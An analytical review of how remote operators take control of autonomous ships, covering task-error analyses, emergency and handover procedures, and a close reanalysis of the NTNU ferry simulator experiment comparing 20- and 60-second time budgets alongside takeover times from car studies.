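Suppose the ferry has stopped for the first boat and the second is approaching. The operator sees the ferry stop, assumes the automation has solved the problem and does not look for another boat. The alarm should correct this mistake, but the operator may be busy with a different ferry or may think the alarm refers to the first boat. An operator who understands the alarm may still wait to be certain before pressing the button. Once in control, the operator may misjudge which boat will arrive first, or judge correctly but move the ferry too slowly.

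The early errors are easier to recover from than the later ones. An operator who misses either the second boat or the alarm may still notice the other. After the operator presses the button, however, the ferry only carries out commands, and none of the listed tasks would help the operator catch a bad manoeuvre.

Cheng and colleagues treated the alarm as a single task for simplicity, although they acknowledge that the operator also has to understand and assess it. Someone designing a takeover request would need to divide this task into hearing the alarm, working out which ship sent it, understanding the reason and deciding whether to believe it. A well-designed request could help the operator with each step.

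### What the list of errors leaves out

The number of errors an analyst finds depends heavily on the scope of the analysis and how finely the tasks are divided. Cheng and colleagues found seven in the ferry case. They count 22 in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019), which analysed the tasks of operators ashore, and 190 in earlier work by members of their team. The totals can't be used to judge which ship is safer, but the longer lists are useful because they include errors the short one lacks, such as sending a command to the wrong ship, which becomes possible when one operator looks after several.

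Thieme (2020) describes concurrent task analysis as "success-oriented", meaning that it lists what has to go right. Analysts then derive the errors by negating each task, so "press the button" becomes "does not press the button in time". This works well for late and missing actions but can overlook unnecessary ones. For example, the table does not include the error of taking control from a ferry that was coping well on its own.

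*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, revised 2026) describes a different method that covers this gap. For each command, analysts can ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, too early, too late, too short, too long or wrong. For the command that switches the ship to remote control, they identify three errors this way: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over when required, and taking over at the wrong time.

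Neither method measures how often an error occurs. Zhang and colleagues report that one such analysis found about 51 percent more scenarios to consider when the operator controls the ship than when the operator only supervises it. They conclude that controlling the ship takes more mental effort. That may well be true, but a count of scenarios measures neither effort nor risk, since one common error can cause more accidents than many rare ones. Cheng and colleagues had to put people in a simulator to estimate probabilities.

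The analysis does not give times either, although it shows which times a designer has to measure. If the operator performs the steps one after another, the response time is

response time = noticing + reaching the controls + understanding + deciding + starting to act

and T_MR has to cover the slowest response the designer is willing to allow for. In practice some steps overlap, since an operator can start to assess the traffic while reaching for the controls, and adding separately measured times would then give too high a figure.

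Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*. If a ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, they argue, it must be in a situation that its engineers did not foresee or did not fully understand. Nobody can draw up a task list for such a situation in advance. The objection applies to emergencies in which the fallback fails, but not to all takeover requests. The designers of the Trondheim ferry knew that it could not handle two boats and assigned that case to the operator. Task analysis is useful for such known limits, but its results become less reliable the further a situation is from what the designers considered.

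### An alarm that starts the fallback immediately

Thieme and colleagues used concurrent task analysis to write an emergency procedure for a ferry planned for the Norwegian town of Florø. The ferry would carry up to 25 passengers over 2.6 kilometres with no crew on board, supported by two people ashore. One would stay in the centre, and the other, the safety supervisor, could reach the ferry by boat within minutes.

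The procedure covers fire, flooding and failures that make it unsafe for the ferry to continue autonomously. It has six steps:

1. The ferry detects the problem.
2. It sends an alarm to both people and begins its fallback, which is to hold its position or drop an anchor. If there is a fire, it also starts to fight it. The two people respond and assess the ferry's condition.
3. The safety supervisor sets out by boat. The person in the centre talks to the passengers and calls the emergency services if necessary.
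4. The supervisor reaches the ferry, inspects the damage and helps the passengers.
5. The supervisor steers the ferry to shore by remote control or tows it.
6. The passengers disembark.

Both people should receive, along with the alarm, the type, severity and location of the damage, readings from the fire and flooding sensors, and camera images of the passengers. The ferry itself has to determine whether it still has power and can hold its position, because it must choose a fallback before anyone answers.

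In the model of Rødseth and colleagues, the ship keeps navigating after the request and uses its fallback only if the deadline expires. The Florø ferry would instead start its fallback as it sends the alarm, which gives people more time and suits a slow ferry in sheltered water close to shore. Starting the fallback early would not have helped the Trondheim ferry, which was in danger because it had stopped. Thieme and colleagues also acknowledge that a fire or a sinking hull could make every planned fallback impossible.

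The procedure does not set a time for any step. "Within minutes" may be quick enough for a ferry lying at anchor with a dead motor, but perhaps not for one on fire. According to the paper, the centre's role must come with agreed response times. The analysis covers only the tasks considered most important for risk, so a complete analysis might show that the operators need further information.

### Announcing what the ship will do next

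An alarm can report a condition or announce an action. Porathe illustrates the difference with the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which nearly ran aground off Norway on 23 March 2019. Investigators had not yet published their final report when he wrote, so he pieced together a probable account from earlier ones. On the morning of the accident, the diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. The alarms returned at 13:37, when the ship was in a storm close to land. The first generator shut down at 13:45, and by 13:58 the ship had lost all power, with 1,373 people on board.

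The automation had shut the generators down to protect them. Porathe presumes that the engineers did not realise the oil warnings could lead to a shutdown. They had received plenty of alarms, but apparently none warned them that the engines were about to stop or prompted them to say whether this was a good moment. He suggests that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, even at the risk of damaging the engines, since the ship was only half an hour from sheltered water.

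His proposed display for autonomous ships therefore includes a countdown that gives advance notice of the ship's next manoeuvre. In his example, another ship is approaching from the port side and should give way, and the message includes the collision rule that applies. If nobody responds before the countdown ends, because the operator is busy or the link has failed, the ship carries out its plan.

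An operator who disagrees can choose another manoeuvre from those the ship has worked out, or correct the ship's assumptions. For instance, if the other vessel has announced by radio that it will turn, the operator can select that route for it and the automation will plan accordingly. Full manual control is the last resort. Porathe doubts that people who have spent years supervising automation could still handle a ship entirely by hand, so he thinks it may be safer for them to set a heading and speed or move points on the planned route.

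An operator who picks a manoeuvre from a list cannot push the joystick the wrong way, but may approve a bad plan because it is already prepared. If the countdown runs out without a response, the operator may have agreed, may still be reading or may have left the room, and the ship has no way to distinguish these cases. If the countdown is shorter than the operator needs to understand the encounter, the right to object is of little use. Porathe does not specify how long the countdown lasts.

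The countdown also requires the automation to have a plan. When it has none, Porathe would have it ask the operator for advice or a decision, but insists that it should never hand the ship to somebody who is unprepared. To help prevent this, he proposes operator readiness levels, from which the automation can estimate how long the operator on duty will need to get ready. An operator supervising six ships on the open ocean would be allowed more time than one supervising a single ship as it moors, and each ship would adjust its behaviour accordingly. In the formal model's terms, the automation would receive the current value of T_MR instead of assuming a fixed one. The value would still have to come from measurements and be updated whenever an incident on one ship took the operator's attention from the others.

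### Learning from the change of watch

Ships' officers already hand over control to one another several times a day. In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz (2021) used this practice to design handovers for the German B0 | BZERO project, in which the officer may leave the bridge.

They distinguish expected from unexpected takeovers. In an expected takeover, the officer knows in advance when the automation will need to be relieved, for example before the ship enters shallow water, as in an ordinary change of watch. In an unexpected takeover, something such as a complicated traffic situation takes the ship outside its limits without notice, which is similar to an officer calling the master to the bridge for help. In both cases, the officer learns from a mobile device when to come and why, and can use it to check the situation before reaching the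 bridge.

On the bridge, the system then goes through the following steps.

| Step | Expected takeover | Unexpected takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Status of the system, instructions to the crew, current situation | Status of the system, current situation |
| 2 | Officer confirms identity and ability to take over | Officer confirms identity |
| 3 | Officer signs any changes to the master's orders | Officer takes over |
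| 4 | Condition of the ship, including work in progress | Condition of the ship |
| 5 | Navigation and traffic, with the relevant collision rules | The same, with details of the dangerous vessel and the room to manoeuvre |
| 6 | Chance to look up more information | Recommended manoeuvre, which the officer can accept, change or reject |
| 7 | Checklists and logbook | Review of the manoeuvre |
| 8 | Officer takes over | |

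If the ship is in the middle of a manoeuvre, an expected takeover waits until it is finished.

Expected and unexpected takeovers differ most in when control passes. In an expected takeover, this is the last step, after the officer has received all the information, while in an unexpected one it is the third step, before the system has given details of the dangerous vessel. Hochgeschurz and colleagues moved it forward so that the officer can react quickly, and postponed most of the paperwork until after the emergency. The ferry analysis has a similar order, with the operator taking control before assessing the risk.

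This order is sensible if only seconds remain. But a ship with constrained autonomy is supposed to call early enough for the officer to understand the situation before the deadline, so the automation could keep steering while the officer looks at the traffic. Switching early would give up some of the time the early call was meant to provide. A designer could let the officer take control at any point but leave the automation in control until then.

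The procedure for unexpected takeovers also leaves out the check that the officer is able to take over, although an officer who has just woken up may need it most. Even for expected takeovers, the researchers had not decided how to do this check. Today, the officer going off watch judges whether their replacement seems fit, but software would need another way to assess this.

The evidence behind these procedures is thin. The team started from a shipping company's checklist and the standard procedure for calling the master, then interviewed four experienced officers, two of whom had also served as masters. In three workshops with nautical experts and the system's developers, the team turned the results into procedures for the automated ship. The researchers had also planned to watch handovers on board and in a simulator, but the pandemic prevented this. They caution that people often cannot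 recall every step of a routine task, and that other companies may work differently.

In today's practice, unlike in a handover by software, the officer who calls the master stays on the bridge and can answer questions, including ones that no checklist anticipates. The authors say researchers still need to investigate whether a system can brief a person as well as a colleague can. An operator ashore would depend on that briefing even more than an officer on the bridge, who can look out of the window.

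### Giving the automation time to recover

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and described two roles for the operator of a ship that normally steers itself. A backup operator follows incoming information and decides whether to step in, while a standby operator waits until the system asks for help. When either takes over, the ship switches from remote supervision to remote control.

When a problem arises, the operator receives a high-priority alert, and the system has a fixed period to find a solution by itself. If it finds one, the operator judges whether the solution is reliable and accepts or overrides it. Otherwise, the operator makes a plan. The operator then consults the group leader and carries out the chosen plan. The process repeats until the problem is solved.

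This sequence can end in several ways. The operator may accept the system's solution, reject it and act manually, or act manually because the system found no solution. The operator may also discover a problem that the system missed, in which case there is no alert and no waiting period. In the worst case, neither the operator nor the system detects the problem.

A waiting period can spare the operator work if the system often recovers, but it uses up part of the response deadline. How much this matters depends on when the operator hears about the problem. Suppose that the system detects a problem 60 seconds before the deadline, has 30 seconds to solve it, and has an operator who needs 40 seconds to get ready. If it calls the operator only after its own attempt has failed, the operator is ready after 70 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late. If it alerts the operator at the start, the operator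 is ready after 40 seconds, with 20 to spare. With T_W as the length of the waiting period, the two conditions are

operator called after the waiting period: T_DL > T_W + T_MR

operator alerted at the start: T_DL > the longer of T_W and T_MR

The sequence in the review uses the second arrangement, in which the operator is alerted first. This is safer, but the operator also receives unnecessary alerts about problems that the system goes on to solve, which the waiting period could have prevented. One compromise would be to alert the operator at the start only when the deadline is too short for the system to try first and still leave the operator time to act. On the open ocean, the system could try to solve the problem before alerting the operator, but in a harbour it would send the alert immediately.

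The calculation also leaves out some stages. The operator needs time to evaluate a solution that may appear only at the end of the waiting period, and then to consult the group leader. If the first attempt fails and the process restarts, the deadline does not reset. The review gives no length for the waiting period, so a designer would have to measure how long operators need for the other stages before setting it.

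## The NTNU ferry experiment: 20 seconds against 60

A team at NTNU tested people on the simulated Trondheim ferry to find out how often operators fail to take control, and published the results in two papers in 2024. Veitch and colleagues compared operators' performance under different working conditions. Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Veitch's paper, used data from the same experiment to estimate the probability that a takeover fails.

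### The participants and the trap

Sixteen of the 32 participants were licensed navigators who worked on ferries along the Norwegian coast, and the other 16 regularly played video games. Eleven of the navigators held the highest class of certificate, which allows the holder to serve as master of a ship of any size. The researchers included gamers because hardly anybody has experience of running an autonomous ship from ashore, and they wanted to know whether people used to simulated worlds could also do the job.

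After some training, each participant sat in the simulated remote operations centre and watched the ferry cross the canal by itself. One view showed the whole canal, another showed each ferry up close, and the main view, used for steering, included the ferry's speed and notifications. The simulator recorded the position, speed and heading of every vessel five times a second, and the researchers interviewed the participants at the end.

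In every test, the ferry stopped for one boat and was then in the path of a second. If the operator did nothing, the second boat and the ferry collided. The researchers set the time budget by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat covers about 51 metres in 20 seconds and 154 metres in 60, so for the 20-second budget, the second boat left its berth about 51 metres from the point of collision. The researchers chose these two times after trying the scenario on volunteers.

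*Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels* (Hanssen, 2022) describes an NTNU ferry simulator made for tests of this kind, with extreme scenarios that force participants to take control. The number of collisions in such a test is useful only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how often a real ferry would collide.

Veitch and colleagues report that each participant made a requested takeover first and an unrequested one afterwards. This fixed order makes the two hard to compare, since participants who had just been through one emergency were probably watching for another.

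### Five conditions under different names

The experiment varied five conditions, each with two levels. The two papers use different names for four of them.

| What varied | Levels | Veitch and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's background | navigator or gamer | skillset | experience |
| Time spent watching before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | monitoring time | boredom |
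| Ferries to supervise | one or three | number of vessels | task complexity |
| Time from hazard to collision | 20 or 60 seconds | available time | available time |
| Help from the system | on or off | decision support system | pre-warning |

The "number of vessels" variable covered more than the number of ferries. Cheng and colleagues explain that operators with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats to watch, while those with three ferries had fifteen. Operators with three ferries also had to switch the main view between them and work out which one was in danger. If they did worse, the extra ferries, the heavier traffic or both could be the reason.

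Cheng and colleagues and Veitch and colleagues describe the last condition differently. Cheng and colleagues describe it as whether the ferry sends a takeover request when two boats approach. Veitch and colleagues describe it as whether the operator has a decision support system, and they treat who detects the event, the automation or the operator, as a separate matter. A request alerts the operator that something is wrong, whereas decision support could also help the operator decide what to do. A designer who wants to copy the benefit would need to know which of these the operators had. The account below follows Cheng and colleagues, because their results are more detailed, and calls the condition a warning.

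### How many took over in time

Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as in time if the operator switched the ferry to manual mode before the collision. Everybody managed this with 60 seconds, but with 20 seconds the result depended on the number of ferries and the warning.

| Time budget | Ferries | Warning | In time | Probable count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | one | yes | 100% | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
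| 20 seconds | one | no | 75% | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| 20 seconds | three | yes | 75% | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| 20 seconds | three | no | 0% | 0 of 8 | 0–37% |
| 60 seconds | one or three | yes or no | 100% | 14 of 14 | 77–100% |

Cheng and colleagues report the shares but not the number of trials behind each one. The last two columns are calculated from their other figures. Cheng and colleagues also report ten collisions before the operator took over and three afterwards, and break down the later stages of the test into fractions such as one in eight and one in nine. If they analysed 32 trials, the counts in the table are the only ones that fit all of these numbers. The confidence intervals give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with so few trials.

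The perfect score for one ferry with a warning therefore probably comes from two people, which is too few to justify designing a ferry service on the assumption that 20 seconds is enough under those conditions. The two results of 75 percent are almost as weak, since one more late operator in either group would have lowered its result to 50 percent.

The difference between the two time budgets is much better supported. Ten of 18 operators were late with 20 seconds and none of 14 with 60, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. But eight of the ten late operators had three ferries and no warning. Under the other 20-second conditions, only two of ten operators were late. A short time budget was most dangerous when the operator also had to find the problem unaided among three ferries. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues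 (2025) interpret the experiment in much the same way, as evidence that having too little time is worse without decision support.

Cheng and colleagues tested each condition with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

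| Condition | p-value for its effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Available time | below 0.0001 |
| Warning | 0.0072 |
| Number of ferries and traffic | 0.0353 |
| Monitoring time | 0.1561 |
| Navigator or gamer | 0.9937 |

With five tests, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by accident. A common correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The effects of available time and the warning would still be significant, but the effect of the number of ferries would not. Veitch and colleagues also found that people performed worse with three vessels, with little time and without decision support. This agreement gives some reassurance about the analysis, but both sets of results come from the same experiment.

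The very low p-value for available time may simply reflect that operators with 60 seconds could wait longer before taking control, since even after 40 seconds they would still be in time. The collisions are better evidence that 20 seconds was too short.

### Navigators did no better than gamers

Navigators and gamers had almost the same results (p = 0.9937). Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference on any of their other measures either. Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups brought useful skills but neither outperformed the other.

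Remote operators may still need experience at sea. Participants in the test used a joystick and a screen to control a small ferry on a sheltered canal, and the test was over within a minute. An officer's knowledge of how a heavy ship behaves in wind, or of what another ship's crew is likely to do, had little chance to help. The gamers' familiarity with simulated worlds may also have made up for any advantage the navigators had. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future studies split experience into parts, such as knowledge of traffic situations and skill with the interface.

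The result of the comparison also depended on how the team analysed the data. In a 2023 preprint, Veitch and colleagues reported that gamers had an advantage when they accounted for the number of vessels and decision support, but this advantage does not appear in the published version.

### In time, but too close

Cheng and colleagues rated a takeover as adequate if it came before the collision and both boats were more than 15.4 metres away when control switched. They rated it as inadequate if it came in time but either boat was closer than that, and as a failure if it came too late.

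To estimate how likely each outcome is, the team built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. They drew an arrow wherever the analysis of variance had found a significant effect and filled in the tables with the shares from the trials. The results for the two time budgets follow.

| Outcome | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
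|---|---|---|
| Too late | 0.38 | 0 |
| In time, but too close | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Adequate | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Cheng and colleagues give the figures for adequate takeovers, and the others follow from their tables. For 20 seconds, the network gives the four combinations of ferries and warning equal weight, so the chance of being in time is the average of 100, 75, 75 and 0 percent, or 0.625. It then multiplies this by the chance that the distance is sufficient, which works out at 0.3125:

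0.625 × 0.3125 = 0.195

With 60 seconds, the chance of taking control in time is 1, so the shortfall from 1 to 0.69 is due entirely to distance. About four or five of the 14 operators in this group took control before the collision but with a boat already within 15.4 metres, which takeover times alone would not show.

The 0.20 is less trustworthy than the 0.69. If the earlier counts are right, only eight operators were in time with 20 seconds, two after short monitoring and six after long monitoring. No combination of results from groups of two and six people averages to 0.3125. That figure probably also includes the operators who were late, with their takeovers counted as too close. If so, lateness lowers the network's estimate twice, and the chance of an adequate takeover with 20 seconds would be nearer 0.3. The advantage of 60 seconds would still be large.

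The distance standard shortened the time budget by about six seconds, the time a boat needs to cover 15.4 metres. This left the operator 14 of the 20 seconds, or 54 of the 60.

The standard also applies to the first boat, which passes the stopped ferry and may be within 15.4 metres of it for several seconds before and after. An operator who notices the second boat early and takes control at once, while the first is still going past, is rated inadequate, but one who hesitates until the first boat has gone might get a better rating. Some of the 31 percent may therefore have been rated inadequate because of the first boat, rather than because they were slow to respond to the second. Separate figures for the two boats would show whether this happened.

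After taking control, the operators still had to avoid the boats. Cheng and colleagues rated their steering by the shortest distance to each boat after the takeover, again using the combined lengths of boat and ferry. On the counts that fit their figures, seven of the 22 operators who took over in time kept clear of both boats, 13 came too close to one, and two came too close to both. Three of the 22 had a collision.

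The researchers also asked in the interviews whether the operator had followed a plan for avoiding the boats. They rated the steering as adequate only if the operator had a plan and kept clear of both boats, which has a probability of 0.12 in the network. Many participants evidently had no plan, or had one and still came too close to a boat. This standard is strict for a busy canal, where small boats often pass close to one another. But the three collisions would count as failures under any standard, and a log of takeover times would still list those operators as successes.

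### Whether boredom made a difference

The researchers expected people to lose concentration after 20 to 30 minutes of watching a ferry that needs no help. Their results on this are hard to reconcile.

Cheng and colleagues found that monitoring time had no significant effect on takeover time, but did have one on the distance at takeover, whether the operator had a plan and how close the boats came afterwards. Yet they conclude that boredom has no significant effect by itself, only in combination with available time. They also varied each input of the network in turn to see how much it changed the chance of an adequate takeover. They rank boredom second in one passage about this analysis and sixth in another.

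The direction of the effect is even more puzzling. The table shows how many operators kept clear of both boats after taking over.

| Time budget | After 5 minutes of monitoring | After 30 minutes of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0% (probably 0 of 2) | 50% (probably 3 of 6) |
| 60 seconds | 25% (probably 2 of 8) | 33% (probably 2 of 6) |

The people who had waited longer did slightly better. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. They may also have benefited from half an hour of watching how the ferry and the boats moved. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless infer that a long wait harms perception and suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. This could be good advice, but their data do not support it.

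In their published paper, Veitch and colleagues conclude more modestly that longer monitoring made people more bored but had only minor effects on performance. Their preprint had reported an effect on performance under time pressure. Thirty minutes is a small part of a working shift, so the experiment can't show what happens after six uneventful hours.

Dividing attention between several ferries may be a bigger problem than boredom. In *Gorillas on a boat*, Veitch and Alsos (2023) tested 32 supervisors of a simulated autonomous ferry under several of the same conditions and put a gorilla among the passengers. Sixteen participants did not notice it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Missing the gorilla was related to the number of vessels, but not to how long participants had been monitoring or to their background.

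Cheng and colleagues made sure that participants could see and hear the takeover request, told them to keep watching the screens, and left two errors out of the takeover analysis: failing to monitor and missing the alarm. But a person can watch a screen and still fail to take in what is on it, and an operator at work may not be watching at all. The experiment's failure rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the same situation in real service.

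### From 20 and 60 seconds to a minimum warning

The experiment measured time from the hazard, not from the request for help, so its finding that 60 seconds was enough does not support having a ship call for help 60 seconds before a collision. Suppose the automation took 5 seconds to recognise the danger and send a request, and another 6 seconds were set aside for the minimum distance. The operator would then have 9 of the 20 seconds, or 49 of the 60, to understand the situation and switch.

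Fjørtoft and Rødseth estimated that an operator who is already overseeing a ship can respond in under 10 seconds. The participants were in this position, and five of the six who had a warning and a 20-second budget took over in time. This is compatible with the estimate but does not confirm it, because Cheng and colleagues report only whether participants took over in time, not how long they took. The results do not apply to an operator who is on call and perhaps asleep.

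The experiment also doesn't show how much time is enough. It tested only two time budgets, so its results can't distinguish a steady improvement between 20 and 60 seconds from a jump at 25. Two budgets are also too few to detect the inverted U that Liang and colleagues propose for car takeovers, in which outcomes are best at a middling time budget and worse on either side. Cheng and colleagues conclude cautiously that operators most likely need more than 20 seconds, and they note that other vessels and waterways will require different values.

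Fourteen successes out of 14 also fall far short of a guarantee, since they are compatible with a true rate of late takeovers of more than one in five. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one operator in a thousand would be late, a designer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Simulator studies with a few dozen participants can reveal which conditions are dangerous, but they cannot establish the maximum response time that the formal model requires.

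The two time budgets also do not apply to a larger ship, which needs far longer than the ferry to get out of the way. A cargo ship that needs three minutes to turn could not avoid a collision with only 60 seconds' warning. The time an operator needs to take control may differ too, since an encounter between large ships can be harder to assess, though it usually develops more slowly.

Nobody who had three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning took over in time, but most people did when they got a warning. The clearest practical lesson is that before giving an operator more ships, a company would need good reason to believe that its automation can detect situations it can't handle, because operators with several ships are poorly placed to notice what it has missed. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels under realistic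 conditions.

They cite the NTNU results, and early tests on inland vessels that also point to takeover times above 20 seconds, as a reason for the ship to gain time for its operator. After an alert, a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets both images and text, processes the camera image. It picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set already checked to stay on open water, or holds the vessel in place, and the operator can override it at any time with the joystick. They tested the full sequence on the water with one vessel. In separate tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the hazards almost as well as slower ones. A 10-second answer would use half of a 20-second budget, compared with a sixth of a 60-second one.

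## Takeover times measured in other ship simulators and in cars

The NTNU experiment covered one small ferry on one canal. A few other teams have tested people in ship simulators, with different tasks and timing methods. Car researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, and their studies also show why a takeover time from one experiment can't simply be applied to another.

### Inland vessels

In *Takeover time: Requirements for highly automated inland vessels* (2024), Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues found that takeovers of these river and canal vessels took more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Takeovers would probably take longer on a busy river, where the operator would also have to take in the current, the bends and the other traffic.

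Wróbel and colleagues cite this study and the NTNU experiment for their figure of 20 seconds or more. The NTNU team counted how many operators were late, while the inland-vessel study measured how long people took. Both suggest that 20 seconds is too short, but neither shows that 30 would be enough.

The team also studies takeover preparation separately. One member's University of Duisburg-Essen *Kurzvita / CV* lists two more papers from 2024 on preparation times and their limits.

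### A sudden handover to students, officers and captains

In a Japanese experiment, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, simulated a ship whose automation suddenly gives control to the officers on board. Students, officers and captains started at the controls, but a whiteboard hid the simulator's display until the scenario began, so they knew nothing about the situation beforehand. They then had to avoid a collision with another vessel.

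The researchers looked at whether the participants collided, how long they took to respond and what they did first. Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers responded fairly quickly. They judged they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains responded later, after gathering enough information.

The captains responded most slowly, but both approaches could work, so a short response time is not necessarily a sign of skill. T_MR is supposed to include the time needed to understand the situation, but the ship could manage with a shorter warning if an operator can safely slow down or turn away first and work out the rest afterwards. This would not have helped the Trondheim ferry, for which stopping was the problem.

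The comparison covers only participants who avoided the collision. It leaves out any captain who collided after spending too long studying the display, so taking time to understand an encounter may look safer than it is.

An officer called to an empty bridge starts from a similar position. Hochgeschurz and colleagues point out that the officer may misunderstand what the automation is going to do if its briefing is incomplete. The officer might also have just woken up, unlike the participants in the Japanese experiment.

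### Where remote operators look

In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues studied how people ashore gather the information they need when something goes wrong. Three participants from Japan's National Maritime Research Institute supervised a simulated 16.5-metre ship as it followed waypoints on autopilot. The screen showing the view ahead then failed. The researchers paused the simulation to ask what the operator knew and planned to do. When they restarted it, the operator had to switch to manual control and steer towards the next waypoint. After the screen came back and the ship returned to its route, the autopilot took over again. A second failure ended the test.

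The study cannot provide a takeover time because the operators could think during the pause, while the ship stood still. The three operators also watched the ship in different ways. The most practiced, who had used the simulator hundreds of times, looked at the view ahead for 92 percent of the first part of the test and 79 percent of the second. Another looked at it for 30 and 26 percent of the time and relied more on the chart and the ship's data. All three looked at the chart more in the second part, after they had experienced the failure.

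The screen that failed was the one that two of the three operators relied on most. An operator who has mostly been watching that screen must then work out the situation from the others. In the interviews, the participants wanted to know their own ship's position, speed and rudder angle first, and then the positions, speeds and headings of other ships. If they had to continue without the view ahead, they said they would centre the rudder and stop.

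In a sample from the researchers' log, one operator watched a crossing ship for 18 seconds and then switched between the chart and the ship's data for another 87. The operator had no deadline and might have been quicker with one, but a 20-second limit would have left only two seconds for the chart and data after the 18 spent watching.

This was a trial of the method with three participants, too few to measure remote operators in general. Its most useful finding for takeovers is that the information was spread over several screens with no view astern, whereas a person on a bridge can turn around and look.

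### Hours on watch and minutes in the simulator

The NTNU participants watched the ferry for at most half an hour before anything happened. In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023), six male postgraduate navigation students each completed two four-hour sessions, one from 8:00 to 12:00 and one from 19:00 to 23:00. They remotely controlled a simulated container ship as it left the port of Yantian in Shenzhen, sailed along the coast and returned. Every half hour they left the simulator for five minutes to rate their sleepiness and workload and take reaction tests.

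On a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), the students gave average ratings of 2.9 by day and 4.7 at night. According to the abstract, sleepiness peaked after about 1.5 hours by day and 2 hours at night, then stayed level. The 2-hour peak is uncertain because the detailed results give that figure for the interval between heartbeats. For the sleepiness ratings, they give a peak at about 1.5 hours without separating day from night.

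The timing may also reflect the voyage plan, because everyone met the heavy rain and the thunderstorm between roughly one hour and two and a half hours into the session. The study therefore can't fully separate the effects of time and weather, although sleepiness did not fall again when the rain eased.

| Study | Time on task before the event or peak |
|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues, simulated ferry | 5 or 30 minutes |
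| Li and colleagues, peak sleepiness by day | about 90 minutes |
| Li and colleagues, peak sleepiness at night, according to the abstract | about 120 minutes |

Even the longer monitoring period used by Veitch and colleagues lasted only a third of the time it takes to reach the daytime peak in sleepiness, so it may have ended well before participants were sleepiest.

Car experiments often use still shorter periods before the takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving, and each participant had nine takeovers. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), researchers gave participants a distracting task about 60 seconds before each request. Researchers can record many takeovers in an afternoon with these designs,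 but the participants know that a request is coming.

The students in Li and colleagues' study may have stayed more alert than real operators would. They had more to do than an operator who only watches, because they steered, met another ship, an obstacle or a change of weather every half hour, and regularly got up to go to another room. The night session also ended at 23:00, well before the early morning hours when people are usually sleepiest.

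In the reaction tests, the students took about 0.06 seconds longer at night to respond to a sound and 0.04 seconds longer to choose between responses. A ship at 18 knots travels less than a metre in that time, so this delay hardly matters at sea, but a sleepy operator might also miss a request, misread an encounter or put off a decision. Li and colleagues did not test takeovers, so their results cannot show how many seconds a tired operator should have. To find out, researchers would need a different kind of experiment, with a takeover request sent late in a long, uneventful watch. Each participant could provide only one or two results per shift, which would make the experiment expensive.

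### Drivers usually take a few seconds, but not always

Car researchers have far more data. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Zhang (not the Zhang who reviewed ship operators' displays) combined 129 studies. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), it estimated how takeover time depends on the time budget, the driver's other activities, the form of the request and the urgency. Liang and colleagues report that average takeover times in this research ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds.

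Liang and colleagues' own systematic review, which covers work up to 2025, also includes data from four car manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the review calculates an overall average of 1.14 seconds. It concludes that simulator times can differ substantially from times in real cars. The drivers may explain part of the difference, because manufacturers' test cars normally carry trained drivers whose job is to watch the road, while simulator participants are often busy with a phone or a film.

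These averages don't show how slow some responses can be. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers in which nothing was wrong and drivers did not need to hurry. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those busy with another task were slower and varied more. The slowest takeover took longer than the shorter time budget in the NTNU experiment, even though the driver was already at the wheel.

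Claims Journal (2017) reports that this range led Eriksson and Stanton to recommend designing for all drivers rather than for the average one. They also warned against using times from emergencies to design ordinary handovers. Their results are relevant to constrained autonomy, in which the ship is supposed to request a takeover well before any danger arises, because the operator is then in much the same position as their drivers. The more common car experiment, with a crash seven seconds ahead, is closer to a ship whose automation has requested a takeover too late.

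*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a simulator study by UDV, the German insurers' accident researchers, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 after a drive with heavy distraction. It reports how long it took for 90 percent of them to look back at the road. This figure is more useful to a designer than an average, although one driver in ten is still slower.

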